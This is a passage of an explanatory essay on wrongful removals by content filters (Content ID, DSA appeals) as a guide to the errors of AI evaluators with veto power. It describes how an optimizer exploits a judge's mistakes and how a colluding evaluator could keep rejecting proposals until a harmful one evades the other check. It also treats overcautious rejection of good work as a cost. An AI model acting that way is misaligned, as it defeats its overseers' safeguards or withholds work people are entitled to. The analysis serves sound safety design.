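# Wrongful removals by automated content filters, and what they predict for AI evaluators with a veto

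## What a veto is and how its mistakes are counted

Automated content filters are programs that decide whether a post, video or song may appear on an online service, often before any person has looked at it. YouTube, Facebook and similar services depend on them because of the volume of uploads. *Governing Online Speech*, by the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2021), reports that in the last quarter of 2020 Facebook took action on more than 105 million pieces of content, excluding spam and fake accounts, and YouTube, which was receiving 500 hours of new video every minute, removed over 9.3 million videos. Some of what filters take down is lawful and harmless. There is an unusually large record of these mistakes because services publish counts, users dispute removals and researchers run tests.

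That record is now relevant to developers of AI systems, who have begun to use AI models as filters that judge another system's output or action and can stop it. These developers need to know what kinds of mistakes to expect.

### Authority to reject but not to approve

An AI evaluator is an AI model or classifier that judges the outputs or actions of people or other AI systems. It might grade code, screen a drafted answer for dangerous instructions, or check each click of an agent (software that carries out tasks on its own). *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that a judge's occasional errors are tolerable but become a liability when the judge has final authority over an optimizer, a process that generates and improves candidates over thousands of rounds. The optimizer will find the cases where the judge is wrong and build on them. The paper recommends demoting the judge "from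 oracle to advisor" and first running checks that nobody can argue with.

A veto is the power to stop an item from going ahead, but not to approve it alone, which puts it somewhere between the oracle and the advisor. Work is released only if some other check passes it and the evaluator does not veto it. So however bad the evaluator is, the items released from any given batch are a subset of those the other check would have released by itself.

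Suppose the other check, say a suite of automatic tests, misses one harmful item in 100, and the evaluator misses one in ten. If their errors are independent, one harmful item in 1,000 gets past both. If an attacker corrupts the evaluator so that it accepts everything, the figure rises to one in 100, the same as with no evaluator. If the evaluator could instead approve work alone, about 11% of harmful items would get through without an attack, and all of them would after a successful one.

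An evaluator that rejects too readily deprives its operators of good output, and one that rejects everything halts the work. Operators would easily notice a halt, but they may not notice a steady loss of one good item in fifty.

The argument holds when blocking is harmless, but sometimes it isn't. A self-driving car, for example, still has to steer somewhere after a guardrail blocks its steering command. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's output will violate some plausible reading of a safety rule, and rejects the output if that probability exceeds a threshold. They noted that rejection might mean handing over to a simpler AI with narrower bounds. Similarly, a fallback sends a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. *Safety from Honesty in a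 Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest version of the idea, in which the system withholds an output when the predicted odds of harm from releasing it exceed the odds of harm from abstaining by more than a set margin.

Both proposals aim at a guardrail that is trustworthy by design, with ordinary language models as a stopgap. The case for reject-only authority doesn't depend on having such a guardrail, because this authority offers some protection even when the judge is a model that nobody fully trusts.

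The guarantee is weaker when a rejected worker may try again. An evaluator working against its operators could reject every proposal until it received a harmful one that the other check would miss. If 1% of proposals are harmful and the other check misses 1% of those, such a proposal turns up about once in 10,000 attempts. That is unlikely to happen during a single piece of work, but likely over a long automated run. Capping the number of attempts keeps the guarantee nearly as strong, but means abandoning more good tasks.

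Several existing designs allow for a veto. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) lets each evaluator approve, reject or abstain, and the rule that combines their verdicts can give veto rights to particular classes of evaluator. Kalai (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describes a related scheme in which several models cross-check an output by comparing the probabilities they assign to it. This keeps the chance of an unsafe output within some multiple of the safer model's chance of producing one. The system may abstain when the models agree too little.

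A simulation in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) shows how much reward a cautious guardrail can give up. It ran 10,000 episodes with guardrails of differing caution, which judged each action by the worst harm estimate among the theories of the world that remained plausible. At its most cautious, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, so there were few deaths but also few rewards. Raising the rejection threshold helped little, because the guardrail's estimates tended to overstate harm. At its most lenient, it rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. In that setting, it usually underestimated the harm of truly dangerous actions and overestimated the harm of milder ones, so the same guardrail can be too lenient about some actions and too strict about others.

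### Content filters as a precedent

A content filter has almost exactly this power. It can block an upload or take down a post, but it can't give final approval, since users can still report a post it lets through and a moderator can still remove it. Wrongful acceptances differ from those of an evaluator with a veto, because on most services the filter is the only check before publication, so whatever it misses appears at once. Wrongful rejections work much the same way in both cases, since a single automated "no" is enough to stop the item.

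Three kinds of filter do this work. Matching systems, the first kind, compare each upload with a library of known files. *Do You See What I See?* (Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó, 2021) explains that the system reduces every file to a short fingerprint, or hash, and looks for the same fingerprint in its database. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash tolerates small alterations, and the operator decides how much difference still counts as a match. Microsoft's PhotoDNA finds known images of child sexual abuse in this way. YouTube's Content ID looks for copyrighted sound and video by matching uploads against reference files supplied by rights holders.

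A removal can be wrong even when the filter matches the content correctly. Terrorist footage may appear in a news report, and a film clip in a review may be lawful under the copyright doctrine of fair use, but a hash contains no information about this context. Matching systems also miss altered copies. Douek mentions that people uploaded at least 800 visually distinct variants of the Christchurch massacre video to Facebook.

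Trained classifiers handle material that is not in any library. Engineers show a neural network many labelled examples, and the network learns which features go with which label. It can then score a new image or text. Shenkman and colleagues count detecting clear nudity, blood and particular objects among the simpler tasks, and judging subjective context among the very difficult ones. They reproduce a well-known set of photographs in which chihuahuas look much like blueberry muffins. Scarce examples also make the task harder, and there is far more footage of nudity to learn from than of real shootings.

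The newest filters are language models that read an item along with written instructions and return a verdict in words. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a safety test for agents that operate a computer, receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the agent's proposed action. It classifies the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. Either of the last two verdicts stops the action, and the agent receives a brief explanation and proposes a revised action from the same state. This is a veto with repeated attempts, which gives the evaluator some power to steer the agent. Language models can take in context that a fingerprint leaves out. AI companies already run classifiers and models of this general sort on live traffic.

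### The error measures

A filter makes a wrongful rejection, or false positive, when it blocks or removes an acceptable item, and a wrongful acceptance, or false negative, when it lets an unacceptable item through. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) applies the same division to AI systems. Its "residual risk" is the probability that a guardrail accepts an output, given that the output is harmful. Its "usability loss" covers both the benign content rejected and the delay that checking adds.

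Raw counts of errors mean little without something to divide them by, and the choice of divisor causes much of the confusion in this field. Four ratios recur:

- The false positive rate is wrongful rejections as a share of all acceptable items.
- Precision is correct rejections as a share of all rejections.
- Recall is correct rejections as a share of all unacceptable items.
- The base rate is the share of all items that are in fact unacceptable.

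Suppose a service has 1,000,000 items, of which 10,000 (1%) are bad and 990,000 are good. A filter that catches 90% of the bad items and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones makes 9,000 correct rejections and 9,900 wrongful ones, and lets 1,000 bad items through. Its precision, the share of its rejections that are correct, is 9,000 out of 18,900, or about 48%, so more than half of its rejections are wrong even though it accepts 99% of good items.

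The base rate is what produces this. In symbols, with base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f,

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f).

Holding the filter fixed and changing only the stream of items gives very different results:

| Base rate | Correct rejections | Wrongful rejections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

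The wrongful rejections hardly move from row to row. What changes is the number of bad items there are to find.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, hides the problem. The filter in the example is right about 98.9% of the time, but a filter that rejected nothing would be right 99% of the time. Shenkman and colleagues make the same point about terrorist propaganda: a program that labels everything "not extreme" could be at least 99.9% accurate, so they call such figures practically meaningless. They recommend precision and recall instead, which is sensible, though precision depends on the base rate as well as the false positive rate. They also report that email providers consider a false positive rate above roughly 0.1% too high for spam filtering. At that rate, the filter in the example would make 990 wrongful rejections, and its precision would rise to 90%.

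An auditor who re-examines a random sample of removed posts can estimate the filter's precision. To calculate the false positive rate, the auditor also needs to know how many acceptable posts stayed up, and services seldom publish that number. If half of all removals were mistaken, the filter might have removed 1% of acceptable posts or a third of them.

### Where to set the threshold

Most classifiers return a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold, the level of suspicion at which the filter rejects an item. Lowering the threshold catches more bad items but also blocks more good ones. A better classifier blocks fewer good items for the same number of bad ones caught, but at any given level of technical performance, reducing misses means more false positives, according to a study for the European Parliament that Douek quotes. Douek concludes that moderation at scale will always make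 errors and that the choice is which errors to prefer. Services make that choice in advance for the whole system, as YouTube did in 2020 when it decided to over-enforce.

There is an exact rule for making it. Let p be the probability that an item is bad, cR the cost of a wrongful rejection and cA the cost of a wrongful acceptance, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Rejecting the item is a mistake only if the item is good, so the expected cost of rejecting is (1 − p) × cR. Accepting it is a mistake only if the item is bad, so the expected cost of accepting is p × cA. Rejection is the cheaper course when

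(1 − p) × cR < p × cA,

and solving for p gives the rule: reject when

p > cR / (cR + cA).

The rule comes from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) repeats the derivation and shows that the cost of correct decisions can be set to zero without loss of generality, because only differences in cost affect the decision. The rule also covers the blocked car. If stopping a bad action has a cost d, then cA − d replaces cA, and the threshold rises.

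When the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. When a wrongful acceptance is 99 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection, it is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Rejecting 100 items that each have a 1% chance of being bad blocks, on average, 99 good items and one bad one, so the harm done equals the harm prevented. Above 1%, rejecting an item does less harm on average than accepting it, even though most items just above the threshold are good. Elkan gives the example of a large credit card payment that a bank may rationally refuse even though it believes the payment is probably legitimate. So a filter with a high share of wrongful rejections may be working correctly, given how harmful the operator assumed each error to be. In that case, any objection should be to those assumptions.

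The rule works only if p is a real probability, and a raw score often isn't one. Elkan shows how to correct scores for a change of base rate, assuming nothing else about the items has changed. Suppose engineers train a classifier on examples of which half are bad, then run it on a stream of which 1% are bad. The odds that an item is bad shrink by a factor of 99. A score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%. A score of 50% becomes 1%. An operator who rejects at a score of 50%, believing the two errors equally costly, is in effect treating wrongful acceptance as 99 times worse than wrongful rejection. If the classifier at least ranks items correctly, engineers can instead use a method described by Ling and Sheng and find the best cut-off by trial on labelled examples.

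Everything so far assumes that whoever sets the threshold cares about both costs. If the decider bears none of cR, the threshold falls to zero, and the best policy for the decider is to reject anything even slightly suspicious, however many wrongful rejections result. More generally, Elkan states that when labelling a good item as bad costs no more than labelling it correctly, the best policy is to label everything bad.

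Lawyers know a milder form of this as collateral censorship. *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (Wu, 2011) defines it as a private intermediary's suppression of other people's speech to avoid liability for it. The intermediary does not share the speaker's benefit from speaking, so the same threat of a lawsuit makes it suppress more than the speaker would have held back. In Wu's example, a message board liable for defamation removes the accurate report of corporate wrongdoing along with the fabricated rumour. *Observations on Speech, Danger, and Money* (Keller, 2018) draws on twenty years of experience with liability laws and finds that platforms facing legal risk over speech routinely take it down.

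In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act addresses the problem by removing the liability for many kinds of speech, but not for copyright infringement. Services still bear some of cR, because users and advertisers would abandon a site that blocked everything, which is presumably why none does. An AI evaluator has no customers to lose, and the weight it gives to each kind of mistake depends on its training and instructions. Developers who score it only on the harm it misses have set cR to zero, perhaps without noticing.

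### Unlawful, or only against the rules

Whether a rejection is wrongful depends on the standard, and online services apply two. The law forbids some material, such as defamation or images of child sexual abuse, and a service's own rules usually forbid much more. Brookings' *The Long Reach of Taamneh*, an analysis of the rules that govern what American platforms must carry or remove, uses the phrase "lawful but awful" for legal material, such as medical misinformation and hate speech, that some voters want platforms to take down. Germany's network enforcement law, by contrast, concerned unlawful posts, and gave platforms 24 hours to remove the manifestly unlawful ones and seven days for the rest.

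The same set of removals can look careful or reckless depending on whether it is judged by the service's rules or by the law. Suppose that a service removes 1,000 posts, of which 700 break its rules and 300 of those also break the law. Then 30% of the removals were wrongful judged by the rules, and 70% judged by the law. Both figures are correct, but a critic who cites the second and a company that cites the first will seem to contradict each other even when they agree on every post. Over-removal, in the strict sense, is the removal of material that breaks neither the law nor the service's rules, which here means the 300 posts that broke no rules. Studies that had only the law to go by also count the 400 posts that were lawful but broke the rules.

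## Dispute and appeal records: Content ID and European complaint data

Services that filter content usually let users object, and the number of objections is the most readily available evidence of wrongful rejection. Content ID, YouTube's copyright-matching system, has one of the largest records. It made about 2.5 billion claims in 2025. Uploaders disputed about one in 200 of them and won two-thirds of those disputes. YouTube cites figures like these as reassurance, while its critics cite them as evidence of millions of mistakes a year. How far either side is right depends on how the dispute process works and who decides the outcome.

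### The Content ID process

A rights holder, such as a record label or film studio, gives YouTube a reference file and specifies what it owns and in which countries. When part of an upload matches the file, Content ID places a claim on the video in the rights holder's name. YouTube (2021) stated in its first copyright transparency report that over 99% of claims were made automatically, without anyone looking at the video. Only approved rights holders can supply reference files. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, 4,454 of them used the system that year and accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site.

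The rights holder chooses in advance what a Content ID claim does to a video. YouTube's help page *Learn about Content ID claims* lists three options: block the video, monetise it by running advertisements for the rights holder's benefit, or track its viewing figures. The choice can differ by country. Rights holders chose to monetise over 90% of claims in 2025, so a wrongful claim will usually cost the uploader advertising income but leave the video up. This makes Content ID a milder filter than a true veto. But any active claim blocks a Short, YouTube's vertical video format, if it lasts between one and three minutes, whatever the rights holder chose.

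An uploader who accepts the claim can leave it alone, cut out the matching segment or swap the song for another. For an uploader who objects, YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* and *Appeal a Content ID claim* describe a process with up to four stages:

1. The uploader disputes the claim. The rights holder has 30 days to release the claim, reinstate it or ask YouTube to remove the video. If it doesn't answer, the claim lapses.
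2. If the rights holder reinstates the claim, the uploader can appeal. The rights holder now has seven days, and it can no longer simply insist. It must release the claim, let it lapse, or file a formal removal request under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law that protects services from liability for their users' infringements if they act promptly on such requests.
3. If the rights holder files a valid request, YouTube removes the video and gives the channel a copyright strike. The rights holder can also schedule the removal for seven days later, which gives the uploader time to withdraw the appeal or delete the video and so avoid the strike.
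4. The uploader can answer a removal with a counter-notification, a legal request to restore the video. The rights holder then has ten business days to show that it has taken legal action. Otherwise YouTube puts the video back.

An uploader whose video is blocked can skip the initial dispute and start with an appeal. YouTube terminates a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days, according to a white paper on Content ID by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group.

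Until a case reaches court, nobody outside the dispute decides who is right. YouTube says it can't know what an uploader has licensed or what counts as fair use, so the rights holder reviews the objection to its own claim and then any appeal. Whether an uploader "wins" or "loses" therefore depends on whether the rights holder gives way.

### The dispute figures

In 2025 Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims, and uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%. They won 67.42% of the disputes. That comes to about 8.7 million withdrawn claims, which is 0.35% of all claims, or roughly one in 290. The proportions were much the same in earlier years:

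| Period | Claims | Disputed | Disputes won by uploaders | Withdrawn, as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2021 | 723 million | 0.51% | over 60% | at least 0.31% |
| July–December 2023 | 1.02 billion | 0.41% | 66% | 0.27% |
| 2024 | 2.2 billion | 0.54% | 70% | 0.38% |
| 2025 | 2.5 billion | 0.51% | 67% | 0.35% |

TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* mentions 22 million disputes, a figure based on reading YouTube's "fewer than 1%" as a full 1%. But the dispute rates in the same article, 0.54% for automatic claims and 1.13% for the much rarer manual ones, imply about 12 million disputes.

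Small differences between the rows may not mean anything, because uploaders can dispute a claim at any time and some had longer to do so before YouTube counted. YouTube took its 2021 count in July of that year, when the latest claims were only weeks old, but counted disputes for late 2023 in April 2024. In the table, disputes have grown roughly in step with claims. This would happen if the system made mistakes at a constant rate and uploaders contested a constant share of them, whether that share was large or small.

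For the second half of 2023, YouTube tracked the claims to their final outcome. Rights holders rejected about 1.4 million disputes, and in 94% of those cases the uploader did not appeal. Uploaders filed about 179,000 appeals, more than half of them by skipping the dispute stage, and won 54%, compared with 75% in 2025. Most of the 82,000 lost appeals ended with the uploader withdrawing the appeal or deleting the video, and about 13,500 ended in a removal. Uploaders answered 2,996 of those removals with a counter-notification. Fewer than 1% of counter-notifications led to a lawsuit, so courts rarely tested the claims.

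Successful appeals add only about 0.01 percentage points to the share of claims withdrawn. That share depends almost entirely on the first stage, where a rights holder can let a claim lapse by not responding.

### Why a win is not proof of an error

YouTube counts a dispute as resolved for the uploader if the rights holder releases the claim or lets the 30-day response period run out, and it publishes one total for both outcomes. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report* calls it dubious to count a month's wait as a result in the uploader's favour, but also takes the total as a sign that rights holders don't routinely reject disputes. A record label may give up a valid claim because the video earns too little to justify the time.

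An uploader's loss in a dispute is equally weak evidence that the claim was right. Rights holders rejected about 4.2 million disputes in 2025, and most of these rights holders stood to earn money from the claims they were reviewing. Some of the uploaders presumably had a licence or a good fair-use argument.

Dispute counts also leave out wrongful claims that are corrected without a dispute. One faulty reference file can generate thousands of wrongful claims. In a case YouTube describes, a news channel supplied public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and the system then made claims against other channels that had used it, including the channel of NASA, which had filmed it. YouTube has a team that looks for such files, and when the team removes one, every claim based on it disappears. The published breakdown does not list these claims separately.

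Some common mistakes result from Content ID's method of comparing sounds. EFF points out that a song triggers a claim even if the uploader has paid to use it, because the system has no access to contracts. Musicians who record themselves playing classical pieces long out of copyright receive claims from labels that own other recordings of the same pieces. A ten-hour video of white noise drew six claims, one of them for less than a second of sound. Because the statistics count claims rather than videos, that one video would add six to the total.

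Uploaders disputed 0.51% of claims in 2025, so wrongful claims among those disputed could make up anywhere from none to 0.51% of all claims. This uncertainty about wins and losses could matter less than the error rate among the roughly 2.49 billion claims that nobody disputed. If 1% of those were wrong, there would be about 25 million wrongful claims, more than all the disputed claims combined.

### Whether few disputes mean few mistakes

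*Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, YouTube's statement accompanying the 2021 report, highlights the low level of disputes, particularly for tools that detect matches automatically. The report acknowledges that matching technology can't take account of fair use, but says uploaders are about twice as likely to dispute a claim that a rights holder made by hand as an automated one. The 2024 figures show the same pattern.

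This comparison is better evidence than the low dispute rate. An uploader who fears a strike should fear it whether a person or a program made the claim, so fear alone can't easily explain why uploaders dispute manual claims more often. But the two sets of claims cover different videos. Rights holders make manual claims on videos the system missed, because the uploader disguised the material or used only a few seconds of it. Brief excerpts are more likely to be fair use than whole songs, so the people making manual claims may have had harder cases to judge.

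Many uploaders also leave a claim undisputed because it is correct. Someone who sets a holiday video to a chart hit usually knows that they have no licence for it. Others never meant to earn money from the video, so they lose nothing by leaving the claim in place. And since March 2021 YouTube has warned uploaders about matches before publication, so some of them remove the music at that point. The last two reasons apply to wrongful claims too, since a hobbyist who loses nothing from a mistaken claim has little reason to spend an evening contesting it, and an uploader warned about a mistaken match may remove the music anyway.

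In its response to the 2021 report, EFF argued that the low number of disputes reflects creators' fear of objecting and is not evidence that the filter works. A dispute can lead the rights holder to file a removal request, which brings a strike, and enough strikes end the channel and, for a full-time creator, the business. Rights holders may file a removal request at any point, so even a first dispute carries some risk. A dispute may also alert a person at the rights holder's company to the video for the first time, which is unwelcome if the video criticises the company's work. At a later stage, YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification* requires the uploader to provide a full legal name and contact details and to accept the jurisdiction of an American federal court.

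In the first half of 2021, YouTube recorded 38,864 removals arising from 3.7 million disputes, or about 1%. At that rate, a creator who disputed 300 claims would expect three removals, which could be enough to lose the channel if they fell within 90 days. The 1% average also includes people who backed down in time to avoid a removal. Among lost appeals in late 2023, about five times as many ended in a withdrawal or deletion as in a removal.

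EFF's white paper tells the stories of several people who kept quiet or worked around the filter:

- Harry Brewis, a video essayist with over 600,000 subscribers, made a two-and-a-half-hour review of an animated series whose owner had set Content ID to block every match. He recut the video repeatedly, and each new version drew new matches, until he had checked that no clip ran over five seconds. The work took an extra week and a half, and he paid a lawyer $1,000 to assess the clips.
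- Todd Nathanson, who reviews pop songs, leaves the claims on his videos unchallenged and lives on payments from his viewers instead of advertising.
- New York University's law school posted a panel discussion about how experts judge whether two songs are similar, and Content ID flagged the excerpts. The school's specialists were sure that the video was lawful, but couldn't find out whether losing a challenge would cost them the channel. They held off, and the claims eventually vanished without explanation.

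All of Nathanson's claims would appear in YouTube's statistics as unchallenged. Brewis's final cut would appear as a video with no claim, although the filter had changed what he published. A software agent that revises its proposal until the evaluator stops objecting is in much the same position, and in both cases a log of objections is empty.

EFF campaigns against compulsory filters and chose its own interviewees, so these cases show that the deterrent exists, but not how often it operates. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) has the same limit, because it draws on 135 videos in which creators complained about copyright enforcement. These creators also feared losing their accounts, and they were frustrated by slow appeals and worried about privacy. They criticised abuse of the manual tools nearly twice as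 often as automated claims, even though Content ID makes almost all claims. This fits YouTube's own finding about manual claims.

Lost income is probably a weaker deterrent than strikes for most claims. When both parties want to earn money from a video, YouTube pays the revenue from the period of the dispute to whoever wins, so waiting mainly delays the uploader's income. A block does more damage, because a video's audience arrives in its first days and doesn't come back later. Brewis's producer told EFF that a block one day after release would ruin a video's viewing figures. A creator whose video is blocked may do better to recut it than to win a dispute a month, or even a week, later.

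Some evidence suggests that people will use an intimidating process when they have enough at stake. YouTube has a public web form that anyone can use to request a removal. In 2025, uploaders answered 9.9% of removals made through the form with a counter-notification. That is almost twenty times the dispute rate for Content ID, even though a counter-notification is the most demanding of the steps. These uploaders had already lost the video and received the strike, so they could lose less and gain more by objecting. Removals through the form may also be mistaken more often, since it has none of Content ID's entry requirements. But an objection doesn't show that the uploader was right. In late 2023, YouTube declined to forward three-quarters of counter-notifications because they were incomplete or didn't explain what right the uploader had to the material. One person, for instance, wrote only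 that they had credited the copyright owner.

Soon after the 2021 report came out, the copyright researcher Paul Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, multiplied the 3.7 million disputes by the 60% success rate and concluded that Content ID had made at least 2.2 million unjustified claims in six months. He thought the real number was likely to be much higher, citing research on takedown notices which suggests that only a small fraction of users complain when a service removes their lawful uploads. "At least" is slightly too strong, since some of the 2.2 million were valid claims that nobody defended. His second point is stronger, because even if only a modest share of wronged uploaders stayed silent, the wrongful claims they left undisputed would outnumber those valid ones.

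The estimated share of wrongful claims depends on how many wronged uploaders stay silent. Suppose that every withdrawn claim was wrongful, and that rights holders withdraw every wrongful claim that an uploader disputes. If all wronged uploaders dispute, the share of claims that were wrongful in 2025 is the 0.35% that were withdrawn. If one in ten disputes, it is 3.5%, and if one in fifty does, it is about 17%. YouTube's figures are consistent with all three. The first is hard to believe, because most claims have little effect on the uploader and some uploaders fear a strike, so many are likely not to dispute. The true share is therefore probably well above 0.35%, but we can't tell from the dispute record whether it is 1% or 10%.

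### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The European data come from disputes under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms. Users can contest a decision about their content or account by complaining to the platform, which reviews the decision itself rather than leaving that to the accuser. They can also go to a certified out-of-court body, which is independent of the platform but can't bind it.

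According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. In the first half of 2025, 99% of all moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own rules rather than the law. A reversal therefore usually means a platform accepts that it misapplied its rules, and is weak evidence of whether the post was legal.

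More detailed figures became available in February 2026, when the largest platforms published their first reports on a standard template that the European Commission had introduced the previous July. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the reports for the second half of 2025 and found that platforms had fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million decided complaints, or 39.1%. The rate varied enormously from one service to another:

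| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes, so the 39.1% leaves them out.

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing in the DSA to "a self-graded error rate", but the table is a good reason not to use it as one. The reversal rate for SHEIN, a clothing marketplace, is 93.5%, which is almost certainly far higher than the share of its removals that are mistaken. Sellers have much more reason to complain about a mistaken removal than a correct one. The marketplace may also restore a correctly removed listing after the seller supplies a missing document.

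YouTube's low reversal rate is also ambiguous. YouTube might make fewer mistakes than TikTok, or be more reluctant to admit them. It might also receive a higher proportion of unfounded complaints, which would lower the rate even if its filter were no more accurate. The DSA allows platforms to suspend users who repeatedly file manifestly unfounded complaints, and YouTube imposed 1.5 million of the 1.65 million such suspensions in that half-year. These suspensions may also discourage people with good complaints, as strikes do under Content ID.

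Uploaders won 67% of Content ID disputes in 2025, while YouTube reversed its decision in less than 10% of the European complaints. The two processes cover different subjects and carry different risks for users, and a rights holder can lose a Content ID dispute by not replying, so neither figure can be used to estimate how often YouTube's systems are wrong.

### Independent review and decisions by default

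An outside reviewer should judge disputes more fairly than a rights holder or the platform. The Commission reports that out-of-court bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Maynard counts 7,770 decisions across all the large platforms in the second half of the year, 85.5% of them against the platform.

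Moderation can hardly have worsened that much in six months. Maynard suggests that the cases that reach this stage may be stronger, or that platforms may be too generous when they review themselves. Users probably won a good part of the 85.5% by default, because out-of-court bodies need to see the disputed content and platforms often fail to send it.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, judges whether platforms followed their own rules. It doesn't take copyright cases. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* covers over 10,200 decisions. In 72% of them, the platform hadn't supplied the content, so the centre found for the user without reviewing it. Including these defaults, the centre overturned 88% of the platform decisions that users challenged. In the roughly 2,900 cases where it could review the content, it overturned 59%.

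Even the 59% figure mostly reflects wrongful acceptances. More than 2,100 of the reviewed cases concerned posts that a platform had left up after someone reported them, and the centre disagreed with the platform in 63% of those cases. The centre also reviewed nearly 600 removals and overturned 52% of them. It disagreed most often about restricted goods and services (65% of 100 cases) and less often about nudity (48% of 229) and hate speech (45% of 77). So 52% is the right figure to cite as evidence of wrongful removal, not 59% or 88%.

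A default is weak evidence of whether the platform's decision was right. Platforms sometimes told the centre that they couldn't locate the content or argued that a case fell outside the law. Account suspensions produced most of the defaults. The centre received over 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could decide fewer than 150 after looking at the content, and it overturned only 35% of those. If the rest resemble that small group, most of the users who won by default had no good case. But the group may be unrepresentative, since platforms chose which files to send.

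User Rights, a body in Berlin, has a similar gap in its figures. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings in 2025, but in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. In cases about restricted content where the platform should have supplied the material, 66% of decisions rested on missing information. Eder and Russo work for User Rights and have an interest in showing that it is useful, although they also reported the lower figure.

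Winning an appeal doesn't necessarily bring the post back either. User Rights measured how often platforms ended up treating the content as it had recommended. The rate was almost 90% for TikTok and around 13% for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The number of successful appeals can therefore be larger than the number of reinstatements.

Platforms received only 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints they decided internally. People who go this far tend to be unusually determined or well informed. Appeals Centre Europe received over 1,000 of its reviewed cases from three civil-society organisations that specialise in hate speech, and agreed with them more than two-thirds of the time. Experts who pick their cases carefully should win often, however good the platform's moderation is overall.

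### What appeal counts can measure

Statisticians call this selection bias. Contested decisions differ systematically from uncontested ones, so the error rate in the first group can't be assumed to hold for the second. Even a high reversal rate doesn't show how often a service is wrong overall. In an invented example, two services each remove a million posts. The first is wrong about 1% of them, or 10,000 posts, and half of the wronged users appeal. The second is wrong about 20%, or 200,000 posts, but only one wronged user in forty appeals. Each service also receives 5,000 appeals from people whose posts it was right to remove, and each decides every appeal correctly. Both report 10,000 appeals and a 50% reversal rate, although the second makes twenty times as many mistakes.

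An appeal record counts the decisions that somebody corrected, and even a small percentage of corrections can represent many people. If a reviewer looked at each item and judged it soundly, the count sets a minimum for the number of wrongful rejections. The 306 removals that Appeals Centre Europe overturned after review meet that condition better than the 8.7 million Content ID claims that rights holders dropped, some by not replying.

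Appeal counts are more informative when a service changes its filter and little else, as happened when YouTube relied more heavily on automated removal in 2020, because users' habits are then roughly constant. To find the error rate itself, someone has to re-examine a random sample of uncontested removals or upload material whose status they already know, as researchers have done with Content ID. A developer who logs how often people override an AI evaluator's vetoes also needs this kind of evidence, because few overrides may mean that the evaluator is accurate or that the people who could have overridden it didn't think it worth their time.

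## Tests with known answers: trial uploads and samples of takedown notices

Trial uploads and random samples of past decisions avoid the bias in appeal records because researchers work out the right answers themselves instead of relying on complaints. Trial uploads also show what the filter missed, and researchers can use them to calculate a false positive rate because they know how many acceptable items they uploaded.

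Gray and Suzor (2020) measured how often Content ID blocks YouTube videos, but not how often it does so wrongly, because they had no independent verdict on any of the removals. They started from a random sample of 76.7 million videos, sorted about 13 million of them by subject and recorded which had disappeared and why. Content ID blocks were more common than formal DMCA takedowns. When a video of someone playing a computer game was removed, the usual reason was a claim by a music rights holder.

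Ulrich Kaiser, a German music professor, ran a much smaller test that did have known answers. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube's Content-ID Flags Music Prof's Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads*, he began it after YouTube flagged one of his teaching videos. He uploaded recordings from before 1963 of works by composers who had been dead for more than 70 years, so neither the music nor the performances were still under copyright in Germany. Above the Law's *Takedowns Over Classical Composers Highlight Problems Of Automated Content Filtering* (2018) quotes his account of receiving one claim after another and appealing against each. A claim on Beethoven's Fifth Symphony let the video stay up, but with advertisements. Kaiser's test shows that such mistakes happen repeatedly, but it can't show how common they are, because he chose famous pieces that many labels have recorded.

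### The Content ID upload study

*Out of Tune*, a 2025 conference abstract by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, reports the largest published test of this kind. They uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode, so that only people they invited could see them. Rights holders searching by hand would not have found the videos, so the results should reflect the automated system alone.

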